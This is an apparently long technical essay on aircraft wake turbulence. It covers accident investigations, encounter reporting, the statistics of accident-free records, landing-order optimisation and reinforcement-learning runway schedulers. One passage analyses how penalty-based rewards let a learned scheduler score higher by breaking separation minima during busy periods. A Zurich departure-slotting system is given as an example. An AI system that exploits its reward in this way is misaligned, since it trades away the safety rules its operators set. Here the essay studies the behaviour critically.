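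According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Delta Air Lines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-9-14, N3305L* (1973), the DC-9 had already flown two approaches behind the DC-10 that morning. Controllers had used radar to keep the aircraft about 6 miles apart, and both approaches were uneventful. On the third, the DC-9's pilots were flying visually and asked to land behind the DC-10. The tower agreed and added "caution turbulence". The DC-9 turned onto final approach 2.25 miles behind the DC-10 and followed the same path 53 to 54 seconds later.

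The air was stable, and a light wind blew from behind and slightly across the runway. The crosswind cancelled the sideways drift of the DC-10's left vortex, which stayed over the centreline about 60 feet up. In a computer simulation of the encounter, the vortex first rolled the DC-9 gently to the left. The correction to the right carried it into the centre of the vortex, where the force reversed and rolled it right at 57 degrees a second. The wingtip reached the ground 1.3 seconds after that roll began. The rolling force was 12 percent greater than the DC-9's controls could counter.

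The FAA already required controllers to keep other aircraft 5 miles or 2 minutes behind a heavy jet, but only if the following aircraft was flying under instrument rules or radar control. A pilot flying visually got a warning and had to judge the gap. The NTSB thought this was too much to expect of pilots, who are poor judges of distance and cannot see a vortex. In a 1962 study, a pilot with about 1,000 flying hours misjudged a distance of 3 miles by as much as 2.5 miles. The NTSB also suspected that the two smooth approaches had made the crew less wary, since pilots who often hear the warning and meet no turbulence may start to ignore it.

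In July 1972 the FAA required every aircraft except the two largest types, the Boeing 747 and the C-5A, to stay at least 5 miles behind a wide-body DC-10 or L-1011. Until then, a wide-body following another heavy jet had needed only 3 miles. In December the NTSB, in *Safety Recommendations A-72-213 thru 218* (1972), asked for minima based on both aircraft and the weather, and for at least 3 minutes' separation in the meantime whenever conditions helped vortices to last. The FAA replied that new standards of this kind were unnecessary, and Europe introduced pair-by-pair minima fifty years later.

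The accident showed that 54 seconds was too short for that pair of aircraft in that weather, but it did not establish how long would have been enough. Investigators calculated that the vortex could have stayed near the threshold for more than 2 minutes if nothing had broken it up, and they could not say whether an extra minute would have saved the DC-9.

### Five encounters behind the Boeing 757

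Between December 1992 and December 1993, five aircraft approaching US airports rolled out of control, some only briefly, in the wakes of Boeing 757s. The NTSB's *Safety Issues Related to Wake Vortex Encounters During Visual Approach to Landing* (1994) used radar data to reconstruct the spacing between each aircraft and the 757 ahead.

| Place | Follower | Gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billings | Cessna Citation business jet | 2.78 NM, 74 s | Near-vertical dive, 8 killed |
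| Orlando | MD-88 airliner | 2.5 NM, 65 s | 13-degree roll at 110 feet, landed |
| Denver | Boeing 737 | 1.35 NM, 32 s | 23-degree roll, lost 200 feet, go-around |
| Salt Lake City | Cessna 182 light aircraft | 38 s | 90-degree roll, crashed, 3 minor injuries |
| Santa Ana | Westwind business jet | 2.1 NM, 60 s | Steep dive, 5 killed |

All five pilots were flying visually, and some did not know how close they were to the aircraft ahead. The Orlando crew believed they were 4 miles behind. At Santa Ana the gap shrank from 3.8 miles to 2.1 in 46 seconds, mainly because the two aircraft were on converging tracks.

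Pilot judgement only partly explains the Billings accident. The 757 weighed 255,000 pounds and the Citation 13,000, but the US scheme classed both as "large" and required only 3 miles between them. The Citation was 0.22 miles, or about 6 seconds, short of that. The NTSB calculated that the extra 6 seconds would have made little difference to the wake, and concluded that light jets needed more than 3 miles behind a 757. ICAO's rules would have required 5 miles and Britain's 6.

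The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Cessna 550 Citation II N6887Y, Friday 18 December 1992*, however, gives the official probable cause as the pilot's failure to follow the published procedures and provide his own wake separation. Both findings are reasonable, but a researcher who trained a model on probable causes would label the Billings accident as pilot error and lose the evidence that the minimum was too small.

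The FAA later increased the distances behind the 757 and lowered the weight at which an aircraft counts as heavy from 300,000 pounds to 255,000. Some warning signs had come earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA Had Data on Jet Wake Dangers in ’91* reported that two researchers had measured the 757's wake for the agency in September 1990. In October 1991, fourteen months before Billings, attendees at a Washington conference heard that the 747 and the 757 had significantly higher rates of reported encounters in Britain than the other types studied. The NTSB found little evidence that the 757's wake was unusually strong for its weight, but the 757 was the heaviest type in a very broad category.

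Wake categories can also fail to protect smaller aircraft. SKYbrary's list of *Accident and Serious Incident Reports* includes a Piper PA-28 that rolled uncontrollably and hit the ground upside down in 2009 while landing about a mile behind an S-76 helicopter. Both aircraft counted as Light, so a scheduler that followed ICAO's table would have had no wake rule to apply.

### How pilots report encounters

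Britain started a voluntary reporting scheme for wake encounters in 1972. When a pilot or controller reported an encounter, staff added radar recordings, weather data and sometimes flight recorder data, then decided whether a wake had caused it. They received 86 reports in 1990 and 87 in 1991. Critchley and Foot (1992) used reports from Heathrow approaches to study how the incident rate varied with spacing, wind, traffic and time of day. The scheme also led the British regulator to move from three weight categories to four in 1982, because some aircraft types were particularly badly affected behind Heavies.

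That kind of analysis needs details a pilot may not have. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *Wake Vortex Encounter Reporting Form for Air Navigation Service Providers (ANSPs)* asks controllers to collect the exact model of both aircraft, the runway, the phase of flight, and the vertical and horizontal spacing.

EUROCONTROL's *EVAIR Bulletin No 25* gives European figures for 2018 to 2022. They come from voluntary reports by air traffic control providers and more than 300 airlines, which flew about 34 million flights in those years. Wake encounters made up 2.85 percent of the air traffic reports. If that share refers to the roughly 11,000 reports that remain after excluding GPS failures and confused call signs, there were about 310 wake reports, or one for every 110,000 flights. If it refers to all 25,700 reports, there were about 730, or one for every 46,000 flights.

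These rates cover the whole flight, and 47 percent of the encounters reported in 2021 and 2022 happened en route. EUROCONTROL rated most encounters as low severity but gave no percentage for the severe ones. The more dangerous encounters tend to happen at lower altitudes. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (2013) warned that a significant proportion of reported British encounters occur below 200 feet, and the Flight Safety Foundation's *Data Show That U.S. Wake-turbulence Accidents Are Most Frequent at Low Altitude* (2002) found that accidents are also concentrated near the ground. The total number of reports is therefore a poor guide to the risk on final approach.

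How severe wake encounters look also depends on who collects the reports. The NTSB counted 51 probable wake accidents and incidents in the United States between 1983 and 1993. Forty of them substantially damaged or destroyed the aircraft, and 27 people died. The American cases look more severe than the European ones because the NTSB mostly recorded events too serious to go unnoticed, while Europe's scheme also collected reports of minor encounters.

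Many encounters never reach either kind of database. In 1994 the FAA did not require pilots to report them, and the NTSB thought some pilots did not do so because they feared punishment for flying too close. Other pilots mistake a mild wake for ordinary turbulence. NASA runs a confidential reporting system, but pilots use it only if they know about it and want to. AIN's *NASA’s ASRS Callback* (2023) describes one report to that system, from the captain of a Challenger 350 business jet that met a wake on a visual approach to San Francisco while a Boeing 777 was landing on the parallel runway.

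Differences in reporting habits can reverse an apparent trend. In 2022 EUROCONTROL recorded more go-arounds than the year before, while the airline association IATA recorded fewer. EUROCONTROL suggested that the airlines in the two datasets report differently. A fall in wake reports after an airport changes its minima could therefore mean fewer encounters or less reporting.

### What an accident-free record can show

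Suppose an airport introduces a new way of spacing aircraft and has no wake accident in *N* landings. If each landing carries the same small accident probability *p*, the chance of no accident in *N* independent landings is

(1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ e^(−*pN*)

The 95 percent upper bound on the accident rate per landing, *p*, is the value at which the chance of seeing no accidents in *N* landings falls to 5 percent. That happens when *pN* = ln 20, or about 3, so the bound is about 3/*N*. After 300,000 landings without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100,000.

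Showing with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below 1 in 10 million landings takes about 30 million landings without an accident. A runway that lands 40 aircraft an hour for 17 hours a day handles about 248,000 a year, so this would take about 120 years. If one accident occurs, the upper bound on the rate rises from 3/*N* to about 4.7/*N*, where *N* is the number of landings, and the time needed rises to about 190 years.

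Pooling airports shortens the wait. EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026) reports 11.1 million flights in its network in 2025, so the whole network would need a little under three years. But pooling requires airports to have the same minima, the same tools and a similar mix of aircraft, and they don't.

A landing tests the wake minimum only if the follower's spacing is close to that minimum, the leader's wake is strong enough to matter, and the air is calm, but the calculation counts every landing equally. If 1 landing in 100 meets these conditions, 30 million landings contain only 300,000 tests, and the bound for those dangerous cases is 1 in 100,000. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which would change if more small jets landed behind wide-bodies or if a learned scheduler's software were updated.

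Near misses accumulate faster than accidents. An airport could use flight recorders to count rolls below 1,000 feet that exceed a chosen angle. If there were none in 300,000 landings, a little over a year's traffic on the busy runway, that would put an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on their rate. Deriving an accident rate from this also requires an estimate of how often such a roll ends in a crash. The old NTSB files can't provide one because they omit most of the rolls that ended safely. Near misses are still useful for comparing aircraft types or spacing rules, as the British reports on the 757 were, as long as people report them equally often in each group.

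### What this means for training data

A model can only learn to recognize wake accidents from examples, and there are hardly any. At EUROCONTROL's rates, a year of landings on the busy runway would include two to five flights with a reported encounter. About half of those encounters would be en route, and most would be mild. A model that always predicted "no encounter" would be right more than 99.99 percent of the time but useless as a safety tool.

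Recorded landings also provide little evidence about smaller gaps. Suppose an airport has 100,000 recorded landings of a Medium behind a Heavy, all at 5 miles or more, and none ended in an accident. The bound for that spacing is 3 in 100,000. At 4 miles, *N* is zero, so there is no bound. In the extreme example of Flight 9570, the two approaches at 6 miles went smoothly but did not predict the outcome of the one at 2.25 miles.

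The few small gaps between aircraft in the records can also mislead a model. Pilots judged some of these gaps by eye, and others come from windy days at airports with time-based separation. A model trained on the gaps without wind data could learn that 4 miles is safe in calm air as well.

Even if the minima stay unchanged, the past accident record doesn't fully show that an automated scheduler is safe. If controllers aiming for a 5-mile minimum have usually delivered about 6 miles, the past accident rate reflects 6-mile gaps. A scheduler that delivers 5.1 miles every time breaks no rule, but it puts far more following aircraft close to the limit. Its safety then depends on the minimum itself, which was justified by comparison with older required gaps that controllers rarely delivered exactly.

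*X-VORTEX* (2026) describes a model that learns from mostly unlabelled lidar scans of wakes. The model forecast the short-term movement of vortices and clearly outperformed models trained only on labelled scans, especially when labels were scarce. This could improve predictions of where a wake will be, but the scans do not include the roll of a following aircraft or the pilot's recovery.

Simulation can supply examples of failures that are rare in real data. Engineers test airborne collision-avoidance systems, which also have few real accidents to learn from, on large sets of simulated encounters. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) drew some of its encounters from a statistical model of nine months of US radar data. Others had miss distances spread evenly from zero upwards, so close passes were far more common than in real traffic. A similar test for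 landings could simulate thousands of small jets following wide-bodies in calm air. The results would depend on how accurately the wake and the pilot's reaction were modelled. In the Flight 9570 simulation, an autopilot stood in for the crew. When engineers who were not pilots tried flying it by hand, every attempt to correct the first roll took the DC-9 towards the vortex core.

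## The mathematics of landing schedules

Recorded traffic shows only the landing order that controllers chose. To find out whether another order would have been better, researchers treat the choice as an optimisation problem, called the aircraft landing problem, and compute the best schedule from the arrival times and the separation minima.

### The problem in symbols

Suppose *n* aircraft are approaching one runway. A schedule gives each aircraft *i* a landing time *t*ᵢ, and it is acceptable if it obeys two rules:

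- Every aircraft lands inside its time window: *E*ᵢ ≤ *t*ᵢ ≤ *L*ᵢ.
- If aircraft *i* lands before aircraft *j*, then *t*ⱼ ≥ *t*ᵢ + *s*(*i*, *j*).

*E*ᵢ and *L*ᵢ are the earliest and latest times at which aircraft *i* can land, and *s*(*i*, *j*) is the minimum time between the landings of *i* and a later aircraft *j*. At an airport with several runways, the schedule also assigns each aircraft to a runway. *Memory-Guided Tree Search with Cross-Branch Knowledge Transfer for LLM Solver Synthesis* (2026) applies the separation rule to every pair of aircraft on the same runway, including pairs with other landings between them.

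Many schedules obey both rules, so researchers also choose a quantity to minimise. For throughput, it is the landing time of the last aircraft. For punctuality, it is the total delay. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer-Augmented MCTS for Aircraft Landing Problem*, use a more general cost. Each flight has a target time *T*ᵢ, a cost *g*ᵢ for every second it lands early and a cost *h*ᵢ for every second it lands late:

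cost of flight *i* = *g*ᵢ × max(0, *T*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ) + *h*ᵢ × max(0, *t*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)

Late landings burn fuel, and early ones add to congestion at the airport.

The difficulty comes from the word "if" in the separation rule, because the solver has to decide which aircraft of each pair goes first. Beasley, working with Krishnamoorthy, Sharaiha and Abramson (2000), in *Scheduling aircraft landings*, wrote the problem as a mixed-integer program, in which some unknowns are times and others are yes-or-no choices. In the usual form, *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if *i* lands before *j* and 0 otherwise, and the rule becomes

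*t*ⱼ ≥ *t*ᵢ + *s*(*i*, *j*) − *M* × (1 − *x*ᵢⱼ)

where *M* is a very large number. When *x*ᵢⱼ is 1, the last term vanishes and the minimum applies. When it is 0, the right-hand side is so negative that the rule has no effect.

Fifty aircraft make 1,225 pairs, each with a yes-or-no choice. A solver usually starts by letting the choices take fractional values, which makes the problem easier and gives an optimistic bound on the answer. But if every *x*ᵢⱼ is one half, *M* cancels almost all the separation rules, so the bound is weak and the solver may have to try a great many combinations. Beasley's team added constraints to strengthen the bound.

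Once the landing order is fixed, the times are easy to find. To minimise the last landing time or the total delay, each aircraft lands as soon as its time window and the aircraft ahead allow. If landing early is penalised, the times come from solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. *Beyond Algorithm Evolution* (2025) separates ordering from timing in this way. A language model helps design the search for a good order, and a linear program sets the times. The results are near-optimal on most of the single-runway tests.

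### Two Heavies and two Mediums

Balakrishnan and Chandran (2010), in *Algorithms for Scheduling Runway Operations Under Constrained Position Shifting*, give these minimum times between landings, in seconds.

| Leader | Heavy follower | Medium follower | Light follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 96 | 157 | 196 |
| Medium | 60 | 69 | 131 |
| Light | 60 | 69 | 82 |

The separation times come from the FAA's distances, assuming a 5-mile final approach. Approach speeds of 150, 130 and 110 knots for the three aircraft classes reproduce all nine times. For example, two Heavies 4 miles apart land 96 seconds apart at 150 knots.

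The 157 seconds for a Medium behind a Heavy is longer than the 138 seconds the Medium needs to fly 5 miles because the faster Heavy pulls away during its final approach. The two are 5 miles apart when the Heavy starts that approach. The Heavy then flies its last 5 miles in 120 seconds, while the Medium needs 277 seconds for its last 10.

The original table uses the US classes "large" and "small", which Hu and colleagues relabel "medium" and "light". The new labels cause an error when a Light follows a Medium. ICAO requires 5 miles for that pair, which takes 164 seconds at 110 knots. A schedule that allows 131 seconds would put the Light a mile too close.

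Suppose two Heavies (H) and two Mediums (M) are all ready to land, and the first lands at time zero. The two weight classes can be ordered in six ways.

| Order | Gaps (s) | Last landing (s) | Sum of landing times (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M M H H | 69 + 60 + 96 | 225 | 423 |
| M H M H | 60 + 157 + 60 | 277 | 554 |
| H M M H | 157 + 69 + 60 | 286 | 669 |
| M H H M | 60 + 96 + 157 | 313 | 529 |
| H H M M | 96 + 157 + 69 | 322 | 671 |
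| H M H M | 157 + 60 + 157 | 374 | 748 |

The best order finishes 149 seconds before the worst, although every order uses the same four aircraft and obeys the same minima. The difference comes from the long gap required when a Medium lands behind a Heavy. Landing the Mediums first avoids this gap, while alternating the two types, starting with a Heavy, requires it twice.

Grouping aircraft by class saves more time as the queue grows. Each extra switch from Heavy to Medium and back adds 52 seconds, because the two separations total 157 + 60 seconds instead of 96 + 69. Ten Mediums followed by ten Heavies take 1,545 seconds from first landing to last, or 44 landings an hour. If they alternate, starting with a Medium, they take 2,013 seconds, or 34 an hour.

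The ranking of landing orders also depends on the objective. M H M H is the second-best order for throughput, but M H H M has a shorter average wait. An algorithm that is optimal for one objective can therefore score poorly on a benchmark that uses another.

### How time windows and fairness limit grouping

Real aircraft arrive at different times. Suppose the four come in the order H, M, H, M, and their earliest landing times are 0, 60, 120 and 180 seconds. First come, first served still takes 374 seconds. Landing both Mediums first now takes 336 seconds, because the second cannot land before 180 seconds. The best order is H M M H, which finishes at 286 seconds and differs from first come, first served only in the last two places.

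Grouping the Mediums first would also be unfair to the first Heavy, which could have landed at time zero but would land at 240 seconds, after two aircraft that arrived behind it. If more Mediums kept coming, a program that only maximised throughput could postpone that Heavy each time it recomputed the schedule, until the Heavy reached the end of its time window. Flights of an airline that mostly flies large aircraft would then wait longer so that other airlines' flights could land sooner.

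### What NP-hardness does and does not imply

Four aircraft can land in 24 orders, ten in about 3.6 million, and twenty in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. *A Hybrid Tabu/Scatter Search Algorithm* (Soykan, 2016) also describes mathematical models of runway scheduling as NP-hard.

NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving every case of it would give one for every problem in NP. Whether every problem in NP has such a method is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

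NP-hardness does not imply that scheduling takes exponential time, because even if P and NP differ, the worst-case running time could lie between polynomial and exponential.

NP-hardness also concerns the hardest cases the definition permits, with any separation times and time windows, and real traffic is more regular. Balakrishnan and Chandran describe a 1980 algorithm by Psaraftis that treats aircraft of the same type as interchangeable. For *n* aircraft of *N* types, its running time grows in proportion to *N*² × (*n*/*N* + 1)^*N*, or about 12,000 steps for 30 aircraft of three types.

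The shortcut treats aircraft of the same type as interchangeable, so they cannot have their own time windows. It also depends on having few types, so more precise wake rules can make the scheduling problem harder. EUROCONTROL's pair-by-pair scheme, for example, has separate minima for 103 aircraft types, and for 103 aircraft, one of each type, the formula gives about 10³⁵ steps.

Checking a finished schedule is easy. For 50 aircraft, a program needs to compare 1,225 pairs of landing times with the separation table and check 50 time windows. NP-hardness is not an argument for a learned scheduler, because the same cases are hard for a trained model, and its training does not guarantee that a quick answer is the best one.

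### Limiting how far each aircraft can move

In 1976 Dear proposed constrained position shifting, a restriction that makes the problem fairer and easier. No aircraft may land more than *k* places away from its position under first come, first served. With *k* = 2, the eighth aircraft in the queue can land anywhere from sixth to tenth. Dear's reasons were that controllers have limited room to reorder aircraft and that airlines may not accept large departures from the original order.

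Researchers did not at first know whether the restriction still made the problem easy once they added time windows and rules about which aircraft may overtake. In 2004 Carr conjectured that solving it would still take exponential time in general. Balakrishnan and Chandran then found a fast algorithm based on dynamic programming, which builds a solution in stages and keeps only the best way of reaching each stage.

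The algorithm fills the landing order from first place to last. At each place, it records the last 2*k* + 1 aircraft to land. Because no aircraft can move more than *k* places, any two partial schedules that end in the same list have landed the same set of aircraft. They can differ only in the order of the earlier aircraft and in the time taken, so the algorithm keeps only the faster one.

Suppose *k* = 1 and the aircraft are numbered by their place in the original queue. If aircraft 3, 4 and 5 land third, fourth and fifth, then aircraft 1 and 2 must have landed before them, in one order or the other. Only the quicker of those two orders can be part of the best schedule.

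The earliest landing time *T* for the last aircraft in a list, *j*, follows from the lists that could come one place before it:

*T*(*j*) = max( *E*ⱼ , smallest value of *T*(*i*) + *s*(*i*, *j*) )

Here *i* is the last aircraft in one of those earlier lists, and the algorithm drops any *i* that would land after its latest time.

With the four aircraft above and *k* = 1, there are only five possible orders. M H H M has the earliest third landing, at 216 seconds, but the last Medium lands 157 seconds after that, at 373. H M M H has its third landing at 226 seconds and finishes at 286. A scheduler that always chose the quickest next step would miss H M M H, while dynamic programming keeps both orders under consideration until the end.

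The number of steps is proportional to *n* × (2*k* + 1)^(2*k* + 2), where *n* is the number of aircraft. It rises steeply with *k* but only linearly with *n*, and in practice *k* is at most 3. Balakrishnan and Chandran timed a program for 50 aircraft on an ordinary 2 GHz computer.

| Largest shift *k* | Steps per aircraft, by the formula | Time for 50 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | under 0.001 s |
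| 2 | 15,625 | 0.012 s |
| 3 | 5,764,801 | 0.914 s |

The tests used random arrivals modelled on traffic into Denver from the north. Each aircraft could land up to a minute before its predicted time or up to an hour after it, and aircraft on the same route could not overtake each other. At 40 arrivals an hour, the best order shortened the schedule by around 5 percent, enough for two or three more landings an hour. Average delay usually fell too, although the program minimised only the time of the last landing.

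That gain is much smaller than in the example of ten Heavies and ten Mediums, where grouping added ten landings an hour. The difference comes partly from the position limit and partly from the pattern of arrivals. When traffic is light, the runway has idle gaps, and an aircraft that can arrive only a minute early often cannot fill them.

The same fast method needs some changes to handle other objectives. To minimise total delay with it, Balakrishnan and Chandran had to leave out the time windows. To give each aircraft its own cost function, they divide time into steps of about five seconds, since controllers cannot set landing times much more precisely than that.

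*Integrated Scheduling Model for Arrivals and Departures in Metroplex Terminal Area* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still uses a position limit in its model of Shanghai's two main airports. The model also stops flights from the same airport from swapping places at the same entry or exit point. A genetic algorithm searches for a schedule by repeatedly combining and altering good candidates. In the case study, it cut arrival delay by about half compared with first come, first served, but it does not prove that its schedule is the best available.

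### When it is enough to check neighbours

The recursion above compares each aircraft only with the one directly ahead, yet the separation rule covers every pair. The shortcut is valid when the minima satisfy the triangle inequality, which requires, for any three aircraft,

*s*(*a*, *c*) ≤ *s*(*a*, *b*) + *s*(*b*, *c*)

If *b* is far enough behind *a*, and *c* is far enough behind *b*, then *c* is at least *s*(*a*, *b*) + *s*(*b*, *c*) behind *a*. By the triangle inequality, this is at least *s*(*a*, *c*), the separation required between *a* and *c*.

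The landing table above satisfies the triangle inequality. Its largest entry is 196 seconds, for a Light behind a Heavy. Putting another Light between them gives 196 + 82 = 278 seconds, and a Medium or a Heavy in between gives more. So for 50 landings, checking the 49 pairs of neighbouring aircraft is enough to ensure that all 1,225 pairs are far enough apart.

When departures share the runway, keeping the required gap between each aircraft and the next does not ensure enough separation between landings. In Balakrishnan and Chandran's table, a departure can follow a landing after 75 seconds, and a landing can follow a departure after 60. If a Heavy lands, another aircraft takes off and a Medium then lands, each at the minimum gap, the Medium arrives 135 seconds behind the Heavy, when it needs 157. A Light in the same position needs 196 seconds. At 110 knots, it is 4.1 nautical miles behind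 the Heavy, when the rule requires 6.

A program that checked only neighbouring operations would approve that schedule. Only 6 of the 216 possible combinations of three operations fail in this way, so a small random sample of traffic might not include one.

Balakrishnan and Chandran state that all longer chains are safe, but their numbers contain an exception. When two Medium departures come between a Heavy landing and a Light landing, the required separations add up to 75 + 60 + 60 = 195 seconds, one second less than the minimum between the two landings. Their algorithm for merging departure queues with arrivals avoids the problem because it compares each landing with the previous landing. One second has no practical importance, but the example shows why a computer should test the inequality on the actual table or check every pair. The pair-by-pair scheme, with 103 types, has about 1.1 million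 combinations of three landings, which a computer can test almost instantly.

### Exact and real-time algorithms since 2025

Two recent papers drop the position limit and search all orders for the best schedule. *Scheduling problems of aircraft on a same runway and dual runways* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) minimises the time of the last operation, and *Real-time optimal delay minimization algorithms* (Lin and Yang, 2026) minimises total delay.

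Both algorithms add aircraft to the schedule one at a time. They first find the lowest-penalty place to insert each new aircraft without disturbing the others, then look for rearrangements around it that would lower the penalty further. The gaps between aircraft depend only on wake class and on whether each aircraft is landing or taking off, so the search can compare combinations of classes rather than individual aircraft. It concentrates on the points where a lighter class follows a heavier one, because most of the wasted time occurs there.

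| Algorithm | Minimises | Runways | Aircraft | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balakrishnan and Chandran, shifts of up to 3 places | last landing | one | 10–50 | under 1 s |
| Lin and colleagues | last operation | one | 30–60 | 0.03–4.9 s |
| Lin and colleagues | last operation | two | 70–100 | 1.2–4.4 s |
| Lin and Yang | total delay | one | 30–60 | 0.14–4.6 s |
| Lin and Yang | total delay | two | 70–100 | 3.7–9.6 s |

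In the two-runway tests, aircraft land on one runway and take off from another no more than 760 m away. The single-runway tests cover landings, take-offs and a mixture of the two.

For comparison, the researchers ran CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program, on the same problems for up to ten minutes each. In five of Lin and colleagues' tests with half-hour time windows, CPLEX found no acceptable schedule. In the hardest landing-only test for total delay, with 60 aircraft, its schedule had an average delay of 19 minutes, compared with 16 for Lin and Yang's algorithm. Running CPLEX for more than an hour made little difference.

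These results show that the algorithms are fast and their schedules are good, but they are weaker evidence that the schedules are optimal. Beating the schedule CPLEX found in ten minutes shows only that CPLEX had not found the best one, and the published results include no lower bound to show how much room for improvement is left. Several of the theorems assume that aircraft can land at any time after the start, whereas the tests have time windows. Lin and Yang prove one result on when an order is optimal only for the case with at most one aircraft per class, and say that the general case is similar.

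The proofs also rely on properties of a table of landing times from Heathrow, which has six classes from A (the largest) to F. Two class B and two class D aircraft take 286 seconds if they alternate, starting with a B, and 210 seconds if both Ds land first, so grouping saves 76 seconds, compared with 149 in the earlier example. Grouping saves nothing between classes D and E, because each follower needs the same gap behind a D as behind an E.

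Computing speed is therefore a weak reason to replace these methods with a learned scheduler at airports that see a few dozen arrivals at a time. A faster model could still help if a planner had to compare thousands of scenarios, or if the problem included routes and several airports.

### What the theory takes as given

A schedule is optimal only for the separation times used to compute it, and those can be wrong. Both recent papers describe their classes as those of RECAT-EU, but their Heathrow separation times come from a 2013 study, published before Heathrow adopted that scheme. The table gives 135 seconds for a class B aircraft behind a class A, which is too cautious because RECAT-EU requires only 4 miles, or about 103 seconds at 140 knots. For a Light behind a class A, the table gives 180 seconds, which is too short for RECAT-EU's 8 miles unless the aircraft averages at least 160 knots,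 which is unusually fast for a Light. Proofs about the algorithm would not reveal either problem, because they assume the table is correct.

The time windows are also inputs. When the runway closes temporarily, Lin and Yang's model postpones every aircraft's latest time by the length of the closure. That is reasonable for an aircraft waiting to take off, but a schedule that satisfies the model could keep an aircraft in the air longer than its fuel allows.

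Finally, the theory assumes that aircraft arrive on schedule. An optimal schedule puts many aircraft exactly at the minimum separation behind the one ahead, and if errors are as likely to shorten a gap as to lengthen it, about half of those gaps will be too small. Soykan argues that this uncertainty can make such schedules unworkable, and so tests each candidate in a simulation with random variation.

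*A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Robust Runway Scheduling*, by Chandran and Balakrishnan, builds uncertainty in landing times into the optimisation. For each level of runway throughput, the algorithm computes the probability that random deviations will break a constraint and require a controller to step in. An airport could use the resulting curve to decide how much throughput to give up for a lower chance of intervention. The probabilities are only as accurate as the estimates of how far real landing times stray from the schedule.

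## Learned schedulers on benchmarks and in simulators

Exact algorithms can order a few dozen landings in seconds, but they assume that aircraft arrive on time. Reinforcement learning attracts researchers partly because a program can train in a simulator where aircraft arrive early or late, and partly because the trained program needs little computing. Its weakness is that the reward only encourages the program to follow the separation rule, whereas an exact solver enforces it.

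### State, action and reward

The designers describe the task as a series of decisions. At each step the program receives a state, a set of numbers that describes the traffic, and chooses an action, such as a landing time for one aircraft. The simulator computes what happens next and returns a reward, a number that rates the result. Training changes the program so that the total reward over a run, or episode, tends to rise. Most designs discount later rewards, so with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that comes 100 steps later counts as about 0.37.

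The three systems this section covers in most detail have an actor-critic design. The actor, a neural network, chooses the action, and the critic estimates how much reward to expect from the current state. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes the actor more likely to choose it again in similar traffic.

To keep schedules legal, designers can subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, block illegal actions before the program chooses, or use conventional code to repair the program's choice afterwards.

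### When a shorter gap pays for the penalty

Suppose the reward falls by 1 point for every second of each aircraft's delay and by 2 points for every second missing from a required gap. In a tightly packed queue, cutting one gap by a second lets every aircraft behind it land a second earlier. With nine aircraft behind the gap, the scheduler gains 9 points and loses 2. Violating the separation rule raises the total reward whenever more than two aircraft benefit, so the policy that maximizes this reward breaks the rule only in busy hours.

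A fixed penalty has a different flaw, because a scheduler that violates the minimum at all scores best by violating it by a large margin. Suppose any violation loses 500 points, whatever its size. In the table used earlier, a Medium behind a Heavy needs 157 seconds. Cutting that to 97 seconds saves 60 seconds for each of the nine aircraft, or 540 points, which is more than the penalty. Cutting it by 5 seconds saves only 45 points. To set either penalty high enough, the designer has to know the longest queue the scheduler will face.

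Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) published a reward of this kind in *Real-time Departure Slotting in Mixed-Mode Operations using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their program released departures into the gaps between landings on runway 28 at Zurich. It earned 2 points for releasing an aircraft and 2 more when the aircraft departed, and it lost 0.15 points for each second that a separation rule was broken. They calculated that a violation has to last about 27 seconds before its penalty cancels the 4 points gained.

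A program that waits can still earn the 4 points by releasing the same aircraft into a later gap, but the reward is discounted by a factor of 0.99 per second, and landings in the simulator come at least 130 seconds apart. If the next chance comes 130 seconds later, the 4 points are worth only 1.1. Releasing the aircraft now is therefore worth 2.9 points more, which offsets the penalty for a violation of about 19 seconds. Waiting loses even more reward when departures in the queue are late.

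The trained program handled more than 5,000 departures without a ground collision, which carried a separate penalty of 100. In 0.18 percent of cases, a departure reached the runway before the landing aircraft had left it, by as much as 24 seconds. In 0.11 percent, a departure followed another too closely, by 5 seconds at most. The penalty for the 24-second violation would have been 3.6 points, less than the gain from a departure. Some of these violations probably happened by chance, because the simulator varied the time aircraft spent on the runway and delayed take-offs by up to 20 seconds. But the reward did little to discourage such violations during training. Pham and colleagues observed that when many departures were late, the program could drop the buffer it usually left between them.

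The Zurich team kept the collision penalty moderate because an untrained program makes many mistakes, and very large penalties discourage it from trying things. With too large a penalty, a scheduler could learn to avoid breaking rules by never releasing an aircraft.

Another option is a penalty that grows gradually. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) uses one for aircraft that must stay 5 miles apart. The penalty is small when the predicted gap is comfortable and climbs steeply as the gap approaches 5 miles. This makes learning easier because the program is penalized before it breaks the rule. But a gap of 4.9 miles is penalized only slightly more than one of 5.1, even though just the first is a violation. The same reward includes terms for staying near the route and issuing few instructions, so the program has to balance separation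 against both.

### Blocking illegal actions

Action masking blocks infeasible actions. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) describes the simplest version. The network scores each possible action, and the code sets the score of every infeasible action to minus infinity before picking the highest-scoring one. The program cannot choose a blocked action even when it explores at random.

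Blocking actions can also make a hard task learnable. In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025), one task limited how many times the program could choose an "off" action. Without masking, a million training steps produced no effective policy. With a mask that allowed "off" only when the forecast for the next period was high enough, the trained programs solved a considerable share of the test cases.

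*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) cites a proof that a standard training method still converges when some actions are blocked. In some fields, working out which actions to block takes too much effort to be practical. It is easy for landings, because code only has to compare a proposed time with those of the aircraft already on the schedule.

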